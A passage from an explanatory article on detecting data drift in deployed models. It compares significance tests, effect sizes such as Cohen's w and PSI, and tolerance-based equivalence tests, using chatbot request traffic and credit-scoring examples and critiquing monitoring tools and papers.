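To locate a change, Ba splits G into each category's contribution. Balance requests account for 61 percent of the chatbot's total. Ba suggests listing any category that contributes more than twice an equal share. With five categories, that means more than 40 percent, so only balance requests are listed. Contributions are never negative in a two-sample comparison, so the operator has to compare a category's share of each sample to see whether it grew or shrank.

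Identifying which categories changed takes more data than detecting that a change occurred. Ba simulated a change in two of five categories, and the method identified exactly those two in 61 percent of runs with 500 records on each side, 83 percent with 1,000 and 98 percent with 5,000.

Ba advises operators always to report a significant result with its p-value, the estimated size of the drift with its interval, and the breakdown by category. The chatbot's product team would then learn that chance is a very poor explanation for the drift, that the drift is small, and that most of it comes from a rise in balance requests. Ba suggests scheduling a refit of how the chatbot handles those requests, without treating the drift as an emergency.

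### Known error rates

The best argument for significance tests is that the operator knows the false alarm rate before collecting any data. The false alarm rate of a fixed cut-off depends on the sample size, as simulations by Potgieter and colleagues showed. With a test, an operator who makes 1,000 checks a year can set the significance level at 1 percent and plan for at most about ten needless investigations. If investigations take little work and missed changes do serious harm, the operator can choose 10 percent instead.

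Without a significance test, the bank could miss the change in its chatbot's traffic. The PSI of 0.036 is far below 0.10, so under the usual rule the bank would do nothing, although balance requests have risen from a quarter of the traffic to a third. The test statistic is about 90, well above the threshold of 9.49, so the bank would know that the change was real, even if it then decided that the change was harmless.

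A non-significant result can also be informative if the operator knows the test's power. Suppose the percentages for the four request types are the true shares before and after a change. With 1,000 requests from each period, a test at the 5 percent level would detect the change only 11 percent of the time, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence against it. Power rises to about 64 percent with 8,600 requests from each period and to 90 percent with about 15,500. At 90 percent power, a non-significant result is good evidence against a change of this kind and size. Ba recommends drawing no conclusion from a non-significant result if power is below 80 percent for the smallest change that matters in practice.

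An operator can use the same reasoning to choose the sample size in advance. Ba's rule for the number of current records is

m ≥ c² n V₂ / (n D² − c² V₁),

where D is now the smallest divergence worth detecting and c is 3.24 for a 5 percent level and 90 percent power. With the chatbot's reference of 5,000 requests and a target of D = 0.015, the answer is about 2,400 requests a week. If the reference is too small, the denominator is zero or negative and no number of current records is enough. For this target, that happens with fewer than about 1,600 reference requests.

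This rule is stricter than necessary for an operator who only wants to know whether something changed. It ensures that the confidence interval for D will usually exclude zero, which takes more data than getting a significant G. Ba's approximation for how G behaves after a small change implies that about 570 current requests would be enough for the same target. The power figures in Ba's simulations do not match the paper's own formulas, so they do not help in choosing between this number and the rule's larger one. An operator who plans to report the interval should use the larger number.

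### Many features and repeated checks

A lending model may have 200 input features. If the bank tests each one at the 5 percent level and none has changed, it will get about ten false alarms in every window. If ten of the 200 have changed and the tests find all ten, the other 190 will add about nine or ten false alarms, so roughly half of the flags will be wrong.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The bank then flags a feature only if its p-value is below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5 percent, but the bank also misses many real changes. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flags that are false alarms.

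The operator sorts the p-values of all K features from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/K. The operator then finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its threshold, and flags that feature and every feature ranked above it in the list. With ten features, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
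| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.10 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Rank 4 is the last rank whose p-value is within its threshold, so the operator flags the first four features. That includes the feature at rank 2, even though its p-value is slightly above the threshold for that rank. The operator would flag five features without a correction and only one with Bonferroni.

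Ba states the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee for independent tests, but a model's features are often correlated, as income and credit limit tend to be. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, point out that correlation makes Bonferroni stricter than it needs to be. Their clearest example is a model that gives each record a probability for each of two classes. The two probabilities sum to one, so a test on the second only repeats the test on the first, yet Bonferroni still halves the significance level for each test.

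They set the significance level from the data instead. They split the reference data at random 100 times, run the whole detection procedure on each split, and use the 5 percent quantile of the resulting p-values as the level. There is no real drift between the two parts of a split, so the procedure should raise false alarms about 5 percent of the time, even when features are correlated. The operator does this once and reuses the level in later checks. With 100 splits, the level depends on about five p-values and is rather imprecise, so more splits would help.

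False alarms also accumulate over time. Ba calculates that an operator who tests one stable input every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Methods that combine evidence across weeks, such as a running total of the G statistics, can control this, but Ba leaves them to later work. A simpler option is to test at 0.1 percent each week, which lowers the yearly chance to about 5 percent. The operator then needs more data to detect the same change. For example, the difference between the two columns of request types would become significant at about 17,800 requests a side instead of 8,600.

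## The case for effect sizes

In a large log, a slight change and a serious one can both have p-values close to zero. Supporters of effect sizes therefore ignore the number of records and act only if the size of the change exceeds a cut-off.

### Measures for categories

Let d_j be the change in the share of bin j, ignoring its sign. Five measures then give these values for the chat assistant's four types of request:

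| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's w | √(Σ d_j² / q_j) | 0.043 |
| Largest change in any share | max d_j | 0.02 |
| Largest relative change | max (d_j / q_j) | 0.05 |
| Overlap | Σ min(q_j, P_j) | 0.98 |
| Weighted effect size | Σ q_j × d_j / √(q_j(1 − q_j)) | 0.028 |

Cohen's w is a standard effect size for chi-square tests. SPSS Tutorials lists rules of thumb for it: 0.10 is a small effect, 0.30 a medium one and 0.50 a large one. The change in requests is less than half of a small effect. The largest change in any share, which engineers call the L-infinity distance, is easier to explain. In this case, no type of request gained or lost more than two percentage points. Du Pisanie and Visagie proposed using the largest relative change in any share. Writing and programming tie on this measure, since 2 points out of 40 and 1 point out of 20 are both 5 percent.

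Du Pisanie and colleagues brought the last two measures in the table to credit scoring. An overlap of 0.98 means that the two distributions agree for 98 percent of records and a net 2 percent have moved to another bin. They recommend the overlap for audiences who don't want p-values. The weighted effect size divides each bin's change in share by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is that bin's reference share. It then averages the results, giving common bins more weight.

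These measures differ most for rare categories. If one type of request grew from 1 to 3 percent of traffic, its share would change by 0.02, the same as for writing, but its relative change would be 2, forty times that of writing. Whether the two changes are equally big depends on what the operator is worried about. A tripling might matter a great deal for medical advice requests but probably wouldn't for limerick requests.

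Cohen's h is a compromise for comparing a single share p₁ with a later share p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁.

The transformation makes the random error of h nearly the same for common and rare categories. The value of h is 0.041 for the rise in writing and 0.15 for the rise from 1 to 3 percent. Ackerman, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices*, considered h for later work because p-values can flag small effects when there is a lot of data. Their printed formula omits the factor of 2, so it gives half the correct value. An operator who copied it and applied Cohen's usual benchmarks for h (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) would miss changes that those benchmarks count as small or medium.

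### The PSI as an effect size

For small changes, each term of the PSI is approximately d_j² / q_j, the approximation used earlier to find the PSI expected from chance. The sum of those terms is the square of Cohen's w, so

PSI ≈ w².

For the four request types, w² and the PSI are both 0.00183. The traditional PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to w of about 0.32 and 0.50, close to Cohen's medium and large effects. The approximation is still good for changes of that size. When half of ten equal bins grow and half shrink by the same amount, a PSI of 0.10 corresponds to a w of 0.31, and a PSI of 0.25 to 0.48.

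A bank that acts on a PSI of 0.25 is therefore already using an effect-size rule. It disagrees with people who recommend w or overlap about which measure to use and where to set the cut-off, but both leave the number of records out of the rule.

The measures do disagree when a bin empties. If one of ten equal bins loses all its records to the other nine, w is 0.33, while the PSI is infinite or depends on how the software replaces the zero. A category with no reference records makes w infinite too, but the overlap and the largest change in any share stay finite.

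The Jensen-Shannon divergence also stays finite. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, part of the documentation for a monitoring library, defines it as

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(q, M),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and M is the average of the two distributions. Many tools report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. For small changes the divergence is about w²/8 if the logarithms are natural, so it ranks such changes almost exactly as the PSI does. The four request types have a divergence of 0.00023 and a distance of 0.015. NannyML gives the range of the distance as 0 to 1, which requires base-2 logarithms. With the natural logarithms in its printed formula, the maximum is 0.83.

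### Measures for numerical inputs

An operator can sort a numerical input such as prompt length into bins and use any of these measures. The Wasserstein distance needs no bins. It is the area between the two cumulative curves, which equals the average distance that records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every prompt became 20 tokens longer, the Wasserstein distance would be 20 tokens. Dividing it by the reference sample's standard deviation gives the normalised version, which an operator can compare across inputs with different units.

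The Wasserstein distance depends on how far records move, so it addresses Tom's complaint that the PSI treats a shift to the next bin like a shift across the whole scale. But it is sensitive to outliers. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes an experiment in which a single data point moved to ever more extreme values. The Wasserstein distance rose in proportion, while the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic did not change. If prompts have a standard deviation of 500 tokens and one user among 10,000 pastes in a million tokens, that prompt alone adds about 100 tokens to the distance, or 0.2 standard deviations.

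### Simulated credit customers

Du Pisanie and colleagues compared the PSI, relative change, weighted effect size and overlap on simulated data, so they knew which inputs had really changed. They generated a reference population of 10,000 customers with ten attributes, and three current populations of the same size.

Nothing changed in the first population. The PSI never exceeded 0.002, the weighted effect size never exceeded 0.02 and the overlap stayed above 0.98. But the relative change reached 0.15 for the customer's province, because some of the nine provinces have only a few percent of customers.

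In the second, they changed two attributes, and the effects on the predicted default rate roughly cancelled out. They moved 10 percent of customers from two recent credit enquiries to none, and 20 percent from having no credit cards with other providers to having one. The weighted effect sizes were 0.12 and 0.33, both above their recommended cut-off of 0.1. The PSI values were 0.095 and 0.20, so by the usual rule the bank would ignore the change in enquiries and investigate the change in cards. The overlaps were 0.90 and 0.80, which matched the 10 and 20 percent of customers moved.

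The PSI for outstanding balance, which had not been altered, was infinite because a few customers fell in a range that was empty in the reference data. The relative-change formula also divides by the reference share, which is zero for that range, so the reported value of 0.04 must exclude it.

In the third population they moved 5 percent of customers between groups in six attributes.

| Attribute | PSI | Relative change | Weighted effect size | Overlap |
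|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | 0.016 | 0.26 | 0.132 | 0.95 |
| Application method | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.100 | 0.93 |
| Gender | 0.008 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.96 |
| Cards with other providers | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.074 | 0.95 |
| Credit enquiries | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.064 | 0.95 |
| Province | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.061 | 0.95 |
| Income (unchanged) | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.009 | 0.99 |

With a cut-off of 0.1, the weighted effect size would miss four of the six changes. For this example, du Pisanie and colleagues instead use 0.05, which catches all six and flags none of the unchanged attributes. This cut-off would also have worked in the other two populations, but the researchers chose it after seeing the values, so its success here is weak evidence that it would work on new data. How well it works also depends on the sample size. With 1,000 customers in each sample instead of 10,000, an unchanged gender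 attribute would exceed 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time.

The cut-off also depends on the number of bins. If each of B bins holds an equal share of the reference data, the weighted effect size is 2 × (1 − overlap) / √(B − 1). A shift that moves about one record in six between ten bins, enough for a PSI of 0.10, has a weighted effect size of 0.104. The same net movement over twenty bins gives 0.071. Cohen's w does not shrink this way, so it is the better choice for an operator who wants one cut-off for inputs with different numbers of categories.

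Relative change did worst. Du Pisanie and colleagues say it identified all six changes, but at the cut-off of 0.2 they use elsewhere, it flags only one of them, along with income, which had not changed. The lowest income group had grown by chance from 3 to 3.7 percent of customers. With 10,000 customers in each sample, the standard error of the relative change is about 0.08 for a group with 3 percent of customers, compared with 0.02 for a group with 40 percent. A single cut-off therefore mostly flags small groups. Income has the same value in the second and third populations, as do the other attributes left unchanged in both, so this is probably one chance result that appears twice.

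They also criticise the PSI for giving application method a value about 2.5 times that of province after a change of the same size. But the shares in their appendix imply true PSI values of 0.0150 and 0.0144, so the gap comes from the samples the computer drew, not from the index.

### Google's choice

The best-known case for effect sizes in machine learning comes from Google. In *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning*, Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues (2018) describe a system that checks more than a petabyte of data a day for the company's models. They wanted alerts that engineers could act on, and they argue that an engineer knows where to look after learning that the most frequent value has changed, but gets little help from a high Kullback-Leibler divergence. They therefore set limits on the largest change in any value's share, accepting that this measure might be less general than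 the chi-square test or the divergence.

Breck and colleagues mention sample size only in a parenthesis, where they add that the chi-square test produces many false positives on large data in which some drift is expected. These flags are not false positives, because the changes they mark are real but negligible. The objection also applies only to the test, since the formula for the divergence doesn't include the number of records. Their case against the divergence therefore rests entirely on its being hard to interpret.

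The largest change in any share is also useful for detecting a large change in one of many categories. NannyML compared samples of 7,000 records spread evenly over 200 categories, with and without a large increase in one category. The largest change in any share showed the increase clearly. The Jensen-Shannon distance and the chi-square statistic hid it because they add up small random differences across all 200 categories. However, the largest change in any share can miss a change spread thinly over many categories, because it depends only on the category that changed most.

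Google still sells a monitoring service that uses this approach. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists the largest change in any category's share or the Jensen-Shannon divergence for categorical inputs, and only the divergence for numerical ones. The established version of the service has a default cut-off of 0.3 for every input, and Google Cloud's *Monitor features* gives the same default for a related product. The software settings for the newer version, which is still in preview, include default measures but no default cut-off.

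A cut-off of 0.3 is very high, because a category would have to gain or lose more than 30 percentage points to trigger an alert. An operator who kept the default would get no alert for a change as large as the year's fall in writing requests to ChatGPT or the weekend rise in personal use of Claude.

### Tools that switch methods

Evidently AI's open-source monitoring library uses both significance tests and effect sizes. According to the company's *Customize Data Drift*, the library by default runs a significance test at the 5 percent level on small datasets. Above 1,000 records, it uses the normalised Wasserstein distance for numerical inputs and the Jensen-Shannon distance for categorical ones, both with a cut-off of 0.1. Evidently AI specifies elsewhere that the 1,000-record threshold applies to the reference sample.

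For free text, the library also bases its drift threshold on the size of the reference set. It trains a classifier to tell current texts from reference texts. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random current text above a random reference text, which is 0.5 for guessing. The library flags drift when the score exceeds 95 percent of the scores from random guesses if the reference set is small, or when it exceeds 0.55 if the set is large.

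The switch makes the monitor suddenly less sensitive as data is added. Suppose a yes-or-no input is evenly split and each sample has 1,000 records. The test flags a change of about 4.4 percentage points. If the operator adds one record to the reference, the monitor switches to the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the input has to move about three times as far, by 12 to 14 points depending on the base of the logarithm, before it is flagged.

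Similar cut-offs can also correspond to very different changes. The table shows how far a bell-shaped input with constant spread must shift to reach each default cut-off, assuming many narrow bins and, except in the last row, natural logarithms.

| Measure | Tool | Default cut-off | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | Evidently | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | Evidently | 0.1 | 0.28 |
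| PSI | Evidently | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Evidently | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Google Cloud | 0.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

In Evidently AI's *Which test is the best?* (2022), engineers shifted three real numerical inputs by a percentage of their mean and compared samples of 100,000 records. The PSI passed 0.1 only when the shift exceeded 10 percent, while the Wasserstein distance tended to respond to smaller shifts. The 10 percent figure does not apply to other inputs, because a 10 percent rise in the mean is large for an input that hardly varies and small for one that varies widely.

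Other tools have kept significance tests. NannyML recommends distances for most purposes, but its Kolmogorov-Smirnov method raises an alert when the p-value is below 0.05. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for the Alibi Detect library, presents the whole task as hypothesis testing.

### Noise in effect sizes

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe their effect size as immune to the problem of large samples. This is right in the sense they intend, because a shift from 50 to 50.5 percent men has a value of 0.01 however many customers the bank has. But a histogram of a small sample is noisy, so measures computed from histograms, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, still depend on the sample size. Evidently AI is wrong to state that comparing histograms removes this dependence.

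Two of NannyML's experiments show the difference. In one, the engineers fixed the observed shares at 50 and 50 percent in the reference and at 80 and 20 percent in the current sample, then increased the current sample from 100 to 1,000 records. The distances did not change, which follows from their formulas. In the other, the engineers drew both samples at random from the same distribution, with 5,000 reference records and between 100 and 3,000 current ones. The distances fell as the current sample grew, although there was no drift.

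Because w² is close to the PSI, chance inflates both by about the same amount. With ten bins and 100 records in each sample, an unchanged input will typically have a w of about 0.4, between Cohen's medium and large effects. An effect size from a sample therefore needs an interval, just as an opinion poll does. If the four request types had the same observed shares in samples of different sizes, the 90 percent intervals for w would be:

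| Requests in each sample | Observed w | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.040 to 0.045 |

With a million requests, the operator can treat the observed value as the true one for most purposes. With 1,000 requests, the data are compatible with anything from no change to a change almost twice as large as the observed one. Every value in all three intervals is still below Cohen's benchmark for a small effect, so an operator who only cares about larger effects could safely do nothing in each case.

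Large logs don't remove the problem if operators compare small parts of them. The Evidently library selects a drift measure based only on the size of the reference, so an operator with 10,000 reference records and a daily batch of 100 gets the Jensen-Shannon distance with a cut-off of 0.1. For an input with ten equally common categories, chance alone would push the distance above that cut-off in more than half of all checks. A significance test would hold the false alarm rate near 5 percent.

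Checking many inputs makes this worse, because the largest of 200 noisy effect sizes will be well above the average. Ackerman and colleagues point out that analysts do not usually adjust effect sizes for multiple comparisons, as they do p-values. An operator can correct for this by widening each interval to account for the number of inputs, then checking that its lower end exceeds the cut-off.

### Benchmarks and consequences

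*A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives conventional small, medium and large effect sizes so that behavioral scientists can look up how many subjects a study needs. These benchmarks are a reasonable starting point for planning an experiment when the size of the effect is unknown. They were not designed for deployed models and don't show what a shift in applicants costs a bank, even though the PSI cut-offs fall close to them.

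In the second simulated population, the PSI reached 0.20 for one attribute, but the average default probability fell only from 9.92 to 9.69 percent, or 23 fewer expected defaults per 10,000 customers. In the third, all six changed attributes had a PSI below 0.025, yet the average rose to 10.67 percent, or 75 more expected defaults per 10,000. Apart from the infinite value for outstanding balance, which occurred in both populations without any real change, the PSI would have led the bank to investigate the second population and ignore the third, where risk changed more. Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures they compare captures the effect on the model's overall result.

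Taplin and Hunt's population accuracy index takes the model into account by comparing the average variance of its estimates for current customers with the average at development. A value above 1.5 indicates a substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a counterexample in which a linear model is built on the values −2, 1 and 1 and applied to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. No value appears in both samples, but the index is 0.86, which indicates no problem. This example is less damaging than they suggest, because the index measures only the precision of the model's estimates, and a linear model's estimates are precise for values fairly close to the old average, as these are. For the logistic regressions that banks use, the index has no simple formula, so analysts have to simulate it.

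An operator can also set cut-offs from its own past data instead of a psychologist's benchmark. Evidently AI's *Deep dive into data drift detection* calls drift detection a heuristic and suggests trying several measures and cut-offs on a stable period and on past periods with known drift. The operator then keeps the combination that finds the known drift with the fewest false alarms. This works only if someone has recorded which past changes did harm, and a new deployment has no such record.

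## The case for testing against a stated tolerance

Traffic to a chat assistant is never exactly the same in two periods, so an operator with enough requests will always find that something has changed. A more useful question is whether it has changed by more than the operator is willing to accept. To answer it, the operator sets a tolerance δ before looking at the data, such as 3 percentage points for each type of request, and replaces the hypothesis of no change with

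|p_j − q_j| ≤ δ for every bin j,

where q_j is again the reference share and p_j the true current share. In the four-type example, no share moved by more than 2 points, so if those percentages are accurate, the change is within the tolerance.

Testing against a stated tolerance is much older than model monitoring. Hodges and Lehmann's *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* dates from 1954 and was reprinted in 2012. The idea's best-known application is in drug trials.

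### Equivalence in drug trials

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. In the 1980s, companies usually tested for any difference at all, and concluded that the drugs were equivalent if the result was not significant and the estimated power was at least 80 percent.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the power approach penalizes precise studies. Suppose a difference of up to 20 units is acceptable and a study finds a difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the company can claim equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant and the claim fails, although the evidence that the true difference is below 20 is much stronger. A monitor with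 a huge log has the same problem because its standard errors are very small.

Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended two one-sided tests instead. If D is the observed difference, SE its standard error and θ the largest acceptable difference, the drugs count as equivalent only if

(D + θ) / SE and (θ − D) / SE

both reach the one-sided critical value, which is 1.81 in this example. One test rules out a difference below −20 and the other rules out a difference above 20. With a standard error of 6, the second ratio is only 1.67, so the claim fails. With a standard error of 2, it is 5 and the claim succeeds. The two methods therefore reach opposite conclusions about both studies.

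The procedure is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. *Multiple testing* (2026), which uses it to compare a new potato variety with an existing one, notes that the two tests need no correction for multiple testing. Both have to succeed, so running two doesn't make a false claim more likely.

### The burden of proof

In a drug trial, the company has to prove that the difference is small, whereas a monitor usually assumes that the change is acceptable until the data show otherwise. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) calls the first approach equivalence testing and the second robust testing. An operator who wants few needless alerts would choose a robust test, while one who has to certify that the traffic still resembles the reference needs an equivalence test.

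With too little data, neither test is conclusive. The table shows the 90 percent interval for the rise in writing requests, assuming a tolerance of 3 points and the same observed shares at every sample size.

| Requests in each sample | Interval for the rise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.6 to 5.6 points | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 points | Undecided |
| 100,000 | 1.6 to 2.4 points | Within tolerance |
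| 1,000,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 points | Within tolerance |

The operator needs about 13,100 requests in each sample to show that writing is within tolerance. More data makes the conclusion firmer without triggering an alert over a small change.

Simply comparing the estimate with the tolerance is not a test. *SILENT* (2025), a paper on timing leaks in software, points out that if the true change exactly equals the tolerance, the estimate will exceed it about half the time. The operator therefore has to add a margin for chance. For differences between average curves, *Functional data analysis in the Banach space of continuous functions* (2017) gives the rule

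largest observed difference > Δ + u / √(n + m),

where Δ is the tolerance, n and m are the two sample sizes, and u depends on the significance level and the variability of the data. The margin shrinks as the samples grow, until only the tolerance is left.

### Testing a whole distribution

Equivalence tests also exist for lists of shares. *Evidence for goodness of fit in Karl Pearson chi-squared statistics* (Staudte, 2019) discusses an example from the statistician Stefan Wellek, in which 100 rolls of a die gave counts of 17, 16, 25, 9, 16 and 17. Pearson's statistic is 7.76, with a p-value of 0.17, so many people would conclude that the die is fair. Wellek instead tried to show that the true probabilities were within 0.15 of a fair die's, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. The observed distance was 0.114, which was not far enough below 0.15 to show this. The rolls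 therefore proved neither that the die was biased nor that it was nearly fair. Under Staudte's stricter definition of nearly fair, a perfectly fair die would need 428 rolls to have a good chance of passing. R Documentation's *gofsimpt* describes free software for Wellek's test.

The choice of distance matters more in a test against a tolerance than in an ordinary test. Every distance is zero when nothing has changed, so they all express the same hypothesis of no change. *Practically significant change points in high dimension* (2025) explains that, with a tolerance, different distances can define substantially different hypotheses. Staudte plots nine dice that are exactly 0.15 from fair. In one, no face's probability is off by more than 0.061, while in another, one face has a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.17.

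An operator who sets the tolerance in percentage points can directly test the largest change in any share with the method in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (Bastian, Dette and Koletzko, 2023). If the largest observed change is below the tolerance, a program finds the two distributions that best fit the data among all pairs whose largest change exactly equals the tolerance. It then simulates many pairs of samples from those distributions. The operator concludes that the change is acceptable if the observed largest change is smaller than 95 percent of the simulated ones. This method allows for chance in both samples.

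Liu and Gandy's tests need no bins. In their simulations, the version based on a normal approximation declared equivalence too often when the tolerance was small. A version based on resampling kept errors within 5 percent, but was less likely to declare equivalence when the distributions were equivalent.

### The Population Resemblance Statistic

Potgieter and colleagues designed a tolerance test for banks as a replacement for the PSI. Their Population Resemblance Statistic is

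PRS = Σ (P_j − q_j)² / q_j,

where P_j is the observed current share. This is simply the square of Cohen's w, 0.00183 for the four types of request. What is new is the way they choose the cut-offs.

They begin with a tolerance δ on every share. If the current sample has m records and the reference shares are exact, m × PRS approximately follows a non-central chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. In this version of the chi-square distribution, the squared normal variables can have means other than zero, and the sum of the squared means is the non-centrality parameter,

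λ = m Σ (p_j − q_j)² / q_j.

The average of m × PRS is about B − 1 + λ, so a larger true change produces larger values.

Many different populations lie within the tolerance, each with its own λ. Potgieter and colleagues use the largest, so that the false alarm rate is controlled for all of them. With an even number of bins, it occurs when half the shares rise by δ and the other half fall by δ:

λ_max = m δ² Σ 1/q_j.

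With an odd number, the largest bin stays where it is. For the four types, the sum of 1/q_j is 20.8.

The bank also chooses a multiplier M, which is 2 in the main examples, to mark a change that is clearly too large. The result is then one of three colors:

- **Red:** m × PRS is above the 95th percentile of the distribution with parameter λ_max. The bank rebuilds the model.
- **Green:** m × PRS is at or below the 10th percentile of the distribution with parameter M²λ_max. The bank keeps using the model.
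- **Amber:** m × PRS is between the two. The bank monitors the model more closely.

The rule for red is a robust test against δ, and the rule for green resembles an equivalence test against Mδ. In simulations with 100,000 samples per setting, about 5 percent of samples were red when the change was δ, and about 10 percent were green when it was 2δ. Every simulated change took the worst-case form, in which half the shares rise and half fall by the same amount, so the simulations don't show how the test handles uneven changes.

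### South African bank data

Potgieter and colleagues applied four methods to 20 samples from the credit portfolios of a large South African financial company. All categories had equal reference shares. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the calibrated PSI, which uses Yurdakul and Naranjo's chi-square result, they counted p-values below 1 percent as red and those between 1 and 10 percent as amber. The table gives the number of green, amber and red results, in that order.

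| Records and categories | Fixed PSI cut-offs | Calibrated PSI | PRS | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 5 | 1, 3, 2 | 5, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 500 in 10 | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 2,000 in 10 | 4, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 10,000 in 20 | 5, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 6 |

The fixed cut-offs gave a red result only in the smallest samples, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test marked every sample of 10,000 red. Potgieter and colleagues regard the PRS as the best compromise. But nobody knows which of these portfolios needed a new model, so the data show only that the methods disagree.

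Much of the disagreement between the PRS and the calibrated PSI comes from how the reference is treated, not from tolerance. Potgieter and colleagues treat the reference as exact for the PRS but as a second sample of equal size for the calibrated PSI, which doubles the PSI's thresholds. If the reference is treated as exact for both, the two give the same color in 13 of the 14 samples with at least 500 records, instead of 8. With these settings, the PRS is in practice very close to an ordinary significance test.

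The green boundary is also inconsistent. By the chi-square approximation, an unchanged population would fail to get a green result in about 45 percent of checks with five categories, 8 percent with ten and 0.4 percent with twenty. A bank that wants to treat its portfolios alike would have to adjust the settings to the number of categories.

### A million requests

The PRS behaves like an ordinary test because of the tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues recommend,

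δ = c × the smallest value of √(q_j(1 − q_j)/m),

with c set to 0.7 in the main examples. The square root is the standard error of an observed share, so the tolerance shrinks as the log grows. For the four types of request it is 0.21/√m. Substituting this into λ_max makes m cancel out, which leaves λ_max at 0.92 for any sample size. The threshold for m × PRS is therefore always about 10.0, compared with 7.81 for a test of no change.

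The example turns red at about 5,500 current requests, compared with about 4,300 for an ordinary test with an exact reference. At a million requests, m × PRS is about 1,830 and the tolerance is 0.02 percentage points, a shift too small to justify rebuilding a model. The original problem returns because this tolerance reflects how precisely the operator can measure a change rather than how much change is acceptable.

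Liu and Gandy suggest setting the tolerance to the smallest value at which the test would have a given power, such as 80 percent, to recognize an unchanged distribution. This value also falls towards zero as data accumulate. Their formula allows the operator to add a fixed minimum, which prevents this, but someone still has to choose that minimum.

A fixed tolerance of 3 points per share gives very different boundaries. The observed PRS in the table is 0.0018 throughout.

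| Current requests | Recommended tolerance | Its red boundary | Red boundary for a fixed 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 points | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 points | 0.0010 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 0.00010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 0.00001 | 0.019 |

With the fixed tolerance, the example never turns red. As the sample grows, the allowance for chance shrinks and the boundary approaches δ² Σ 1/q_j, which is 0.01875. Bastian and colleagues prove a similar result for their equivalence test, which in large samples almost always accepts a change whose true size is below the tolerance and almost never accepts one above it.

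In a very large log, a test against a fixed tolerance is an effect-size cut-off. A PRS of 0.019 corresponds to a Cohen's w of 0.14, slightly more than a small effect. The test is still useful in smaller samples, where it adds a suitable margin for chance. The tolerance also gives the cut-off a concrete meaning. By the same formula, a PSI cut-off of 0.10 corresponds to a worst-case change of about 7 points in each of the four types, which an operator may find easier to judge than a PSI value.

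However, the PRS does not enforce the tolerance on each share. Suppose 5 percent of all requests switch from writing to questions of fact. Both shares then break the 3-point limit, but the PRS is only 0.0146, so the result will almost never be red in a large log. The boundary is calculated for all four shares moving by 3 points, so two of them can move by up to 5.7 points without crossing it. With 20 equal categories, two shares could each move by more than three times the tolerance without being flagged. An operator who cares about individual shares should use intervals for each share or the test by Bastian and colleagues.

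### The missing amber region

The three-color system also fails with a fixed tolerance, because the green and red regions overlap once there are enough requests. At a million requests and M = 2, green extends up to a PRS of 0.074 but red starts at 0.019, so there is no amber region and a value of 0.05 is both green and red. For the four types, the overlap begins at about 480 requests.

Potgieter and colleagues warn that the amber region can disappear if the bank chooses error rates that are too high. With a fixed tolerance, it disappears at any error rates once the log is large enough, because the green boundary approaches M² times the red one. Even with their recommended tolerance, it would disappear with 30 equal categories. Increasing M narrows the amber region because it raises only the green boundary, contrary to their warning that a very large M pushes the boundaries too far apart.

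The solution is to run the same test at two tolerances, computing the 95th percentile once with λ_max and once with M²λ_max. A result below both is green, a result between them is amber, and a result above both is red. At a million requests, the boundaries are 0.019 and 0.076, and the first is below the second at every sample size. Potgieter and colleagues describe this rule in their text, but their formulas for the boundaries don't match it. Even with the corrected boundaries, green means only that the test gave no good evidence of an excessive change, so an operator who needs proof that the change is small also needs an equivalence test.

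### Setting the tolerance

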